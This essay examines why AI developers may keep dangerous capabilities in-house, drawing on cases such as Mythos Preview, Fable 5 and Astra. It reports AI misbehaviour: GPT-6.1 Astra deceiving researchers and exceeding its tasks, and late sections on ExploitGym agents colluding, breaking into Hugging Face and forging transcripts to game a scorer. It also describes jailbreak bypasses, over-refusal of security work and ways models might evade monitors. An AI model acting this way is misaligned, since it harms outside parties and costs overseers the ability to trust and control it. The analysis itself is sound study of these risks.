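# Keeping dangerous AI capabilities in-house: why developers may run their own applications instead of selling the model, and what follows for the economy

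## What it means to keep a capability in-house

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, usually let other people use them for a fee. Some customers type into a chatbot. Others buy API access, which lets their own software send requests to a model that stays on the computers of the developer or a cloud partner. Outside firms use this access to build products under their own names. With in-house operation, the developer keeps the model to itself, runs the application, and sells the product or the result instead of general access to the model.

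By late 2026 developers had a pressing reason to consider keeping capabilities in-house, because they held models they were not sure they could safely sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates. According to them, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they offer the public, and many employees no longer believe that anyone can release these safely. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and reserve them for internal use. Some wanted to stop training new ones altogether. Others thought the top companies could keep the strongest models inside and serve outsiders through products for enterprise work, science, mathematics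 and other fields.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson disputed the premise, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Neither company committed to product-only access or ruled it out. Mills's report is good evidence that the argument is going on, but weak evidence about how it will end, because its sources are anonymous and two dozen people are too few to show how common their view is among thousands of staff.

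Developers have argued about how much of a model to release since at least 2019. In February of that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator in four sizes, but published only the smallest, for fear that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. It released the rest in May, August and November, and meanwhile let four research partners study the larger versions under negotiated terms. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), found minimal evidence of misuse, but it relied mostly on monitoring public forums and could not rule out misuse by states. Students had by then built and published a similar model, so withholding GPT-2 could no longer have protected much. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that OpenAI had chosen the wrong approach, because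 a developer can let people use a model without giving them a file they can copy. He called this structured access. It takes two sets of controls, one over who uses the model and for what, and another that stops users from altering or reproducing the model to escape the first. His main early example was GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI offered to approved users through a web page and an API.

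### Six ways of offering a capability

A developer has several options between giving a model away and withholding it entirely. The table runs from the most open option to the least open.

| Offer | What the outsider can do | What the developer can see | What the developer can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights: anyone can download the trained parameters | Run the model anywhere, retrain it, strip out its safeguards | Only what users choose to publish | Nothing |
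| General API access | Send any request that the rules and filters let through; build products on the model | Requests and answers, unless it has promised not to keep them | An account, a capability or the whole service |
| Tiered access: different strengths for different customers, usually after vetting | The same, with more capability for customers who pass | The same, plus who the customer is and what it says it is doing | One customer's tier, without touching the others |
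| Finished application | Use the functions that the developer chose to build | Activity inside the application | Any function or any user |
| Results only | Ask for a piece of work and receive the output | The order and the material that comes with it | Future orders, but no result already delivered |
| Internal research only | Nothing | Its own staff's use | There is nothing outside to revoke |

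Developers lose the most control over a model when they release its weights openly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that after such a release a developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), supporters of open models agree but see this loss of control as the main attraction, because no single company controls who uses the model or how. Vetting the people who download a model preserves little control, because any of them can pass the file on.

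A capability can also leak through an API. Customers can train their own model on the answers they receive, a practice called distillation, and request quotas only slow this down. Closing a customer's account doesn't take back what they have already learned. When an outside firm uses the API to serve the public, the developer sees the firm's requests but may know little about the people behind them.

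"Finished application" covers a wide range of products. A general chatbot is an application that the developer owns, but users can type almost anything into it, so for safety purposes it is close to an API. The proposals of late 2026 concern narrower products, which the best-known classification of release methods does not treat as a separate category. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) also describes six levels, from fully closed to fully open, but sorts systems by access to the model and its components. A system that no outsider can reach counts as fully closed, even if the developer uses it in a commercial application. This is useful for judging whether researchers can audit a system, but it doesn't let an economist distinguish a company that sells nothing from one that sells applications built on its model but not the model itself.

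Organisations have shared or sold results before without giving access to the system that produced them. DeepMind gave biologists its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions of protein structures associated with COVID-19, but did not build an interface for them to query the model. Laboratories that synthesise DNA to order screen the sequences customers send and make the DNA on their own machines.

A developer that keeps a model internal may only be studying it, or may already have put it to work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it more firmly from development, saying that an internally deployed system is already performing tasks and generating value, though only inside the company.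 In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were making heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out largely by itself) and data generation, and that it had no plans to release the model (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The case shows that a model can do a great deal of work without ever having an outside user. It is not an example of a company pulling a product from the market, since Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to sell. *AI Behind Closed Doors* had forecast in April 2025 that developers might taper off external deployment and use some of their most capable systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems ran.

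Under these definitions, in-house operation can involve either internal or external deployment. The deployment is internal if employees run the model and sell only its output. If customers use the model through the developer's product, the developer has deployed a system externally while still withholding the model itself.

### One capability under each offer

Some AI models can find vulnerabilities, which are flaws in a program that let an attacker break in. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, the company's Astra model can discover new flaws in many kinds of well-defended software and work out how to attack through them. It needs suitable tools and access, but nobody has to direct it along the way. The same ability is useful to a program's owner, who wants to fix the flaws, and to an intruder who wants to get in.

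With open weights, a bank can scan its code on its own machines without showing it to anyone. A criminal gang can also download the weights and retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. If the model turns out to be more dangerous than the developer thought, the developer can only warn people.

Under general API access, the bank and the gang both send their requests to the developer, whose safeguards block many of them, including a lot of legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, its general model GPT-5.6 Sol responded to only 1.5% of requests tied to advanced security work, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. Professional defenders make requests like these too. A developer that offers such a model to everybody this way therefore offers rather little of its dangerous capability.

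Tiered access is an attempt to give defenders more access than other customers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) launched a pilot in February 2026, and Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to a small set of companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* describes the two tiers OpenAI had by August. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as finding vulnerabilities and analysing malware, and Daybreak Red adds more advanced defence and some offensive tasks. In OpenAI's tests, a specially trained model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95% of the advanced requests. The version that Blue members get responded to 2%, hardly more than the general model, so a customer's access to help with the most sensitive tasks depended on whether OpenAI had admitted it to the upper tier.

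The developer might offer the capability as a finished application, such as a scanning service. The customer proves that it owns a body of code, connects it, and receives a list of flaws with proposed repairs. The customer has no way to ask for an attack on somebody else's server. The developer can switch off any function or cut off any customer, but it can also read the customer's code, and some customers will refuse the service for that reason alone.

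If the developer sells or gives away only the results, its staff run the model, for instance on widely used open-source programs, and send each maintainer a report. There could be many reports. Axios reported that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model that Anthropic released to the public, found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. The maintainers have no say in what the developer scans next. If a report leaks before the repair is ready, intruders can use it to attack the software even without access to the model.

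If the developer uses the capability only for internal research, it measures the capability in a sealed test environment and perhaps repairs its own systems. Flaws in everyone else's systems remain until another company's model or a person finds them.

A developer can make several of these offers at once, even for one model. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said it would release Astra broadly but at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. Developers can also change the offer over time. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on unreleased models, proposed using the months before a public release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have access to it.

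### Withholding, restricting and owning

Product-only access is different from restricting who can use a model, though people often treat the two as one decision. 凤凰网's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告：内部AI模型能力过于强大，无法安全发布* (2026), a Chinese account of the Axios report, likens product-only access to the way Anthropic and OpenAI released their strong cybersecurity models. Those releases mainly restricted who could use a model, and some of those users built products with it, which product-only access would not allow.

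Withholding a model means giving outsiders no direct access to it. Anthropic withholds Model 2, and the uses it reported are all internal work, not products for customers.

A developer that restricts use of a model chooses who its customers are. In June 2026 OpenAI started a partner programme that let vetted security companies put GPT-5.5, with its trusted-access permissions, into the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI decides who takes part, but the partners own the applications.

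A developer that owns both a model and the products that run on it is vertically integrated, meaning that it owns successive stages of production. A developer that sells both a chatbot and API access to the model behind it fits this definition, but it withholds nothing and may vet hardly anyone.

A developer that keeps a capability in-house withholds the model from outsiders and owns the application built on it. It need not restrict who uses the application, and could sell it to anyone with a credit card. The safety argument rests mainly on withholding the model, because outsiders who cannot send it arbitrary requests have fewer ways to misuse it. Other firms are excluded because only the developer can build the application. Withholding the model may not require excluding them. Shevlane describes how OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 would probably have let an outside firm build a chatbot that answered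 only mathematics questions, and OpenAI could have checked the incoming requests to confirm that the firm had kept it that narrow. An application can therefore be narrow and monitored by the developer without the developer owning it. Doing the same with a model that can break into well-protected systems would require much stronger monitoring.

Shevlane also addressed the objection that structured access puts power in the hands of developers with something to sell. He replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that spreading a technology widely does not reliably spread power, because people who already have money and legal authority are often best placed to use it. This reply is fairly persuasive for an API, where outside firms still get to use the tool, but weaker when the developer keeps the tool and competes with the firms that used to rent it. The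 case for in-house operation therefore depends on two separate questions. The first is whether it reduces the danger compared with the other offers the developer could have made. The second is what everyone else would lose, including the firms that build on models they do not own and the people who would have bought from those firms.

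## Why a finished application can be safer to offer than the model behind it

The safety case for selling the product and keeping the model runs like this:

1. Some frontier models have capabilities that could help a few people do harm on a mass scale.
2. If outsiders can send such a model any request they like, somebody will sometimes get past its safeguards.
3. A narrow application accepts fewer kinds of request and returns fewer kinds of answer.
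4. The developer can check each result before the customer gets it.
5. The developer can therefore sell the benefit without selling the general capability.

The argument works well for some jobs, such as delivering a fix for a flawed program, but it is weak for open-ended research and most coding, where customers pay to be able to ask for anything.

### Capabilities that could do mass harm

The best evidence comes from cybersecurity. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" under its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. In tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer once the browser opened a file. It also found a way to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-protected operating system. Millions of machines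 run the same few browsers and operating systems, so one working attack of this kind could reach many victims before they receive a fix.

The evidence from biology is weaker. Anthropic asked its Mythos-class models to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a simple virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The models beat specialised protein models without being trained for the task. Anthropic worries that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. But predicting shell assembly is far from designing a weapon, and Anthropic notes that it is the simplest viral trait to predict in this case.

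### Safeguards on a general interface

A developer that sells general access to a model guards it in layers. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers (separate AI systems that watch the exchange and can block it), and checks past use for patterns of abuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past these layers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a single behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. The company thinks that probably nobody can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

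OpenAI's figures also support this. In its own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 83% (1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI adds classifiers and stricter limits for accounts that look risky, so the true figure should be lower, but it won't be zero.

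A developer can catch more attacks by also blocking requests that are probably harmless, but this means refusing some honest customers. The harm from a jailbreak depends on what it unlocks. If it produces an answer that older models give freely, it does little more than embarrass the developer. The safety argument therefore holds only if safeguard failures release the dangerous part of the capability.

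### What a narrow application keeps out

OpenAI already sells an application close to the kind the argument describes. Codex Security monitors a customer's code, confirms suspected flaws and proposes repairs. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), Codex Security had helped repair more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws by April. In a product like this, the developer can write the instructions itself and let the customer supply only the code.

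Although the application's interface is narrower, a hostile customer can still try to steer the model through the code they submit, because a model can mistake part of a text for an instruction. The developer has to guard against this too, but it can set much stricter filters than on a general interface because it has fewer legitimate uses to protect.

The application's output can also be dangerous. A list of flaws can leak, and even a repair reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new. The application is therefore safe only if the results go to the people responsible for the code, and they act before attackers do. Anthropic faced this problem when it ran its Mythos Preview model on widely used software. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company reported flaws to the maintainers and, for many that were not yet repaired, published only a cryptographic hash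 of the details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw but lets the company prove later that it knew the details.

### Results the developer can check

Checking a repair is fairly mechanical. The developer can run the attack against both the old code and the repaired code, then run the program's ordinary tests to see whether anything else broke. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms partly because it was so good at writing attacks, which help confirm that a suspected flaw is real.

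Research is much harder to check, even for the developer's own staff. In the first weeks of internal use, some claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. A developer selling research results would have to check them this closely for every customer. It would also have to judge whether a correct result was safe to hand over. A protein design can do exactly what the customer ordered and still serve a harmful purpose, and the developer can't tell from the design alone what the customer intends.

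Coding falls somewhere in between. According to Anthropic, the payments company Stripe used an early version of Fable 5, a later model, to make a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, work that would have taken a whole team over two months. A developer could sell a job like that as a service, because the customer can describe the end state and both sides can test it. But in everyday programming, a programmer asks for many small things that nobody could list in advance, and an application that handles them all is no narrower than a general chatbot.

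### Copying and theft

Selling only finished work also makes distillation harder. A rival that can ask the model anything can collect answers on every subject it handles well, while a customer who buys repairs gets only those, usually without the reasoning behind them. Enough repairs might still train a decent repair model. Apart from the commercial threat, which a later section covers, distillation is a safety problem because somebody may release the copy without safeguards, as Anthropic warned when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic has a weaker model answer when its classifiers suspect distillation, a milder remedy than withholding Fable 5.

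Withholding the model does far less to prevent theft. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model and can strip out its safeguards, even if the developer has never sold access to it. Running the model only in-house may help a little if it keeps the weights in fewer places. Anthropic, by comparison, let its partners reach Mythos Preview through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as its own. But a developer with popular applications also needs many computers, and a state that wants a model may be more tempted to steal one that nobody can buy. Developers therefore have to improve security before they release a model, and even if they never release it. In August 2026, when Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*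 (2026).

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic provided the fullest test of this argument between April and July 2026, when it restricted a model, sold a version of that model's successor with safeguards, had to withdraw that version, and then put it back on sale.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure the model would not damage the company's systems. On 7 April the company announced that it would not make the model generally available because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. It said the model had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic said in the system card that its safety framework did not require it to withhold the model.

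Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. It monitored their use for signs of abuse but did not block their requests, so that they could do security work that a public model would refuse. Anthropic also scanned open-source programs itself and shared only the results. The maintainers of OpenBSD, the Linux kernel and the video library FFmpeg repaired the flaws it reported.

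The company's own tests showed a large gain in ability. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 on CyberGym, compared with 0.67 for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real software. Mythos Preview could also reliably turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, which Opus 4.6 had managed only twice in several hundred attempts. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that a real attacker would also have to cross.

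The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute's researchers also gave the model a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that by May a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. The institute's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the researchers could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

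Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws, and it is less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding them. At 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on looking for flaws had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same ones. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

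### Fable 5 and the export-control directive

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Fable 5 went to the public. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it. Fable 5 answered all other requests. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would flag some harmless requests, but by its early count fewer than 5% of sessions triggered them. If Anthropic had sold only narrow applications, it would have denied the public general access to the model to stop a small minority.

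Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks. They found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past some of the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on 11 and 12 June. According to an Anthropic source, the government called the company at 1 p.m. on the 12th and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Anthropic did not comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026),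 published that day, it received a directive at 5:21 p.m. barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it would have applied even if the company had kept the models in-house.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A person familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness". An administration official said the government did not treat other companies' models as national security threats because they did not match Mythos.

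Anthropic replied that the researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. It found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested could write that code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, nobody could release a new one.

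Many outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the research, called the behaviour ordinary defensive work. She was one of dozens of security practitioners who signed an open letter saying that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. That claim is too strong, because Epoch AI's measurements put Mythos Preview clearly ahead at exploiting flaws. But the signatories were probably right about the bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome and had given Moussouris the research, but anyone with access to the other models could repeat its comparison, and the government published no evidence against it. Officials could still reasonably worry that one bypass of an unusually strong model's safeguards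 would lead to a worse one.

The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale measures how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right.

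The episode supports the case for in-house operation less than it may seem to. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which is what a scanning application is designed to do. If Anthropic had sold such an application and withheld the model, a customer could have got much the same findings without a bypass. But the customer could not have gone on to probe a general interface for something worse.

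### OpenAI's vetted access and a shelved model

OpenAI was at first more open than Anthropic. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it would extend its vetted-access programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refused less security work. OpenAI wanted to use identity checks and objective criteria because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". That is a fair criticism of Glasswing, where Anthropic picked the defenders. But OpenAI was sharing a less dangerous model. It rated GPT-5.4 "High" for cybersecurity, one level below Critical.

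OpenAI became more cautious as its models improved. In April it had expected versions of its existing safeguards to be enough for upcoming, more powerful models. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it expanded its safety tests. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level, but judged the strengthened safeguards good enough to release the model, at first without its strongest cybersecurity capabilities. The public version came out that month as GPT-6 Astra.

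OpenAI then stopped a release for a different reason. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that, in internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Keeping the model in-house would not solve this problem. A narrow application limits what customers can ask for, but the developer would still be running, on its own computers, a model that oversteps its instructions.

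### The charge of marketing

Critics have long suspected that developers call their models dangerous to make them sound powerful. Sacks accused Anthropic of marketing Mythos as a cyber weapon, according to The AI Daily Brief. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Ben Thompson wrote that Anthropic's cautious rollout was justified, but he sympathised with cynics who asked why the company had released Fable two months later if Mythos was so dangerous.

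Anthropic had answered that question in advance. When it announced Glasswing in April, it said it eventually wanted to offer models of this class to all its users but first needed better safeguards. In June it released the general model and held back the cybersecurity capability that had worried it. Independent tests also count against the charge. Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities were not just "hype", and the AI Security Institute found a real advance over earlier models. *Claude Mythos*, by the blogger thezvi, contrasted Anthropic's decision with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI acted on a general fear and did not know what its model could do.

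The critics have a point that Anthropic gave up less than the headlines suggested. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Logan Graham, who leads the company's testing of dangerous capabilities, said it had never formally planned to make this version generally available. The warning could also be both true and good for business. Thompson thinks this is usual at Anthropic, and he predicted that the company would restrict its API and offer more products tailored to particular kinds of work, citing safety as the reason for both.

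Anthropic, at least, widened its vetted access on October 6, when it opened three tiers to qualifying security professionals. These included access to its most capable models. For Mythos and Astra, "too dangerous to release" turned out to mean too dangerous to release yet, or without limits. Only GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the market, and its cancellation is hard to read as advertising, since few customers want a model that tries to deceive its testers.

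## Why a model used only inside the company can still do harm

OpenAI protected its customers from a model that overstepped its instructions when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But a developer can keep using a model internally after cancelling its release, and developers increasingly use their models to make the next ones. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes handing a growing share of its AI development to AI systems. If this went far enough, a system could design and develop its own successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and may never.

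In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that a developer that does not trust a model with the public should not trust it to build its successor either. He compares doing so to leaving a pit bull at home with the baby because the dog is too dangerous for the park.

### Patel's argument

Patel says a developer would withhold a model for fear that a determined user will get round its refusals and that the monitors reading its reasoning will not notice. He claims that having the model build a successor is more dangerous than releasing it, because the successor will be able to do everything that worries the developer about the current model, and more. He also claims that the problems a developer must solve before a release are a subset of those it must solve before it lets the model build a successor. If so, a model that is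 too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use for that research.

He thinks developers should take time to build safeguards before releasing a model, and that the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own research only if Fable, the version with safeguards, was also publicly available. He would make this a legal requirement, which a later section covers along with other possible rules.

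The subset claim is the weakest part of the argument, because misuse by strangers and misbehaviour by the model are different failures. For research, developers keep "helpful-only" models trained to comply with any request. Its obedience makes such a model unfit for sale, but it might cause no trouble among a few dozen trusted engineers. Another model might refuse every dangerous request from a customer and still cheat on the work its developer gives it. Better vetting of users would make the obedient model safer to offer but would not stop the other model from cheating.

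Patel's best answer is that if monitors can't catch a model helping somebody make a bioweapon, nobody should rely on them to catch a group of agents poisoning the next model's training data. The two jobs use similar tools but are hard in different ways, so a developer could be good at one and bad at the other. On a public service, monitors have to judge huge numbers of strangers quickly without blocking too many honest customers. Inside the company, the developer knows every user, can keep complete records and can hold up a risky action until someone has checked it. But the model itself may be trying to get past the monitors, and it may have written some of their code.

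How far Patel's conclusion holds therefore depends on why the developer is withholding the model. The conclusion follows almost directly if the model deceives its testers, as GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly did. If the developer only fears that a stranger would use the model to break into a hospital's network, the conclusion also requires some reason to distrust how the model itself behaves. The insiders behind the Axios report seem to have both worries. According to Mills, they said the gap between AI's power and people's control over it was widening dangerously fast.

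Replying on the forum LessWrong in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, AdamYedidia (2026) puts the argument in terms of stakes. A developer should take the smaller risk before the larger one, and if it can't accept the smaller, it should not take the larger. This version doesn't depend on the subset claim, but it assumes that building a successor is a larger risk overall than releasing the model publicly, given both the likelihood and the severity of each disaster. Nobody has measured that, and a developer could sincerely believe that a jailbreak is nearly certain and sabotage by its own model unlikely. AdamYedidia found Patel persuasive but doubted that a trouble-free public release would be much evidence that a model was safe to build its successor. That doubt is strongest where the model would have powers inside the company that no customer could give it.

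Patel's argument also doesn't apply to some forms of in-house operation. A developer could use a withheld model only to scan customers' code in a closed environment, and bar it from research. But developers have little reason to limit its use this way. Much of the work Anthropic's staff already do with the unreleased Model 2 can help develop new models.

### What changes inside the company

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, said they expected developers to use weaker safeguards on models they run internally. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so staff who want the most from it have a reason to loosen them. Developers also have less reason to invest in safeguards when no customer will see the model fail.

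Stix and colleagues were more concerned about the permissions a model might have. A model that helps train its successor needs computing power, access to the company's code and the ability to run experiments. Unless the company deliberately limits this access, the model might be able to change how it or its successor is trained or overseen. Engineers can review the code it writes, but it may soon write more than they can read. Stix and colleagues acknowledged how speculative this was, since developers had published almost nothing about their internal practices.

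Kwon and Casper add that employees may be able to rewrite an internal model's instructions, which lets a malicious or careless employee redirect it. An internal model may also call on other AI systems, change the code those systems depend on and start new training runs. No single check, such as a request filter or a periodic audit, would then catch the combined effect.

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests frontier models, objected in January 2025 to safety policies built around testing before public release. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR argued that such tests suit products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers. An AI model can endanger the public before anyone buys it, as a dangerous pathogen can before it leaves the laboratory. METR still considered release tests necessary because they can stop outsiders from using a model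 for cybercrime or weapons. The table compares METR's list of dangers with the two measures from the previous section.

| Danger | Would vetting customers help? | Would withholding the model help? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer uses the model for an attack | Yes, if the vetting works | Yes |
| An employee misuses the model | No | No |
| Someone steals the weights | No | A little, if it means fewer copies |
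| The model pursues aims nobody gave it | No | Only by keeping it out of customers' systems |

Developers can end some of these risks by closing an API or stopping internal use of a model, but somebody could steal the weights for as long as they keep them. METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. Anthropic partly did this with its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, though that was a short review for a model that its staff then used for months.

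Using a model only inside the company has safety advantages. The company knows its employees and can dismiss them, and it can shut the whole system down without breaking a customer's product. These advantages help most against human misuse, and they help against a misbehaving model only if somebody notices in time.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The main model in the attack was an unreleased one that OpenAI calls only a "highly-persistent internal model".

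OpenAI intended every agent to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the proof for any task, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so submitting the generated proof would have been enough.

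In their recorded reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often delegated parts of the work.

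Some agents also falsified their own records. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, roughly 7%, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The forgeries METR found were small tests meant to fool the scorer, not people. But human investigators rely on the same transcripts, and METR could not rule out having missed larger forgeries. This is the best evidence so far for Patel's worry about monitors. Vetting customers would have made no difference, because no customer was involved. The victim was an outside company that had not agreed to take part in the test.

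It is less clear whether a public release would have exposed the problem earlier. Few customers give thousands of agents impossible tasks and a shared way to communicate. OpenAI has also disclosed that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training as early as May, so the first signs appeared where only the developer could have seen them.

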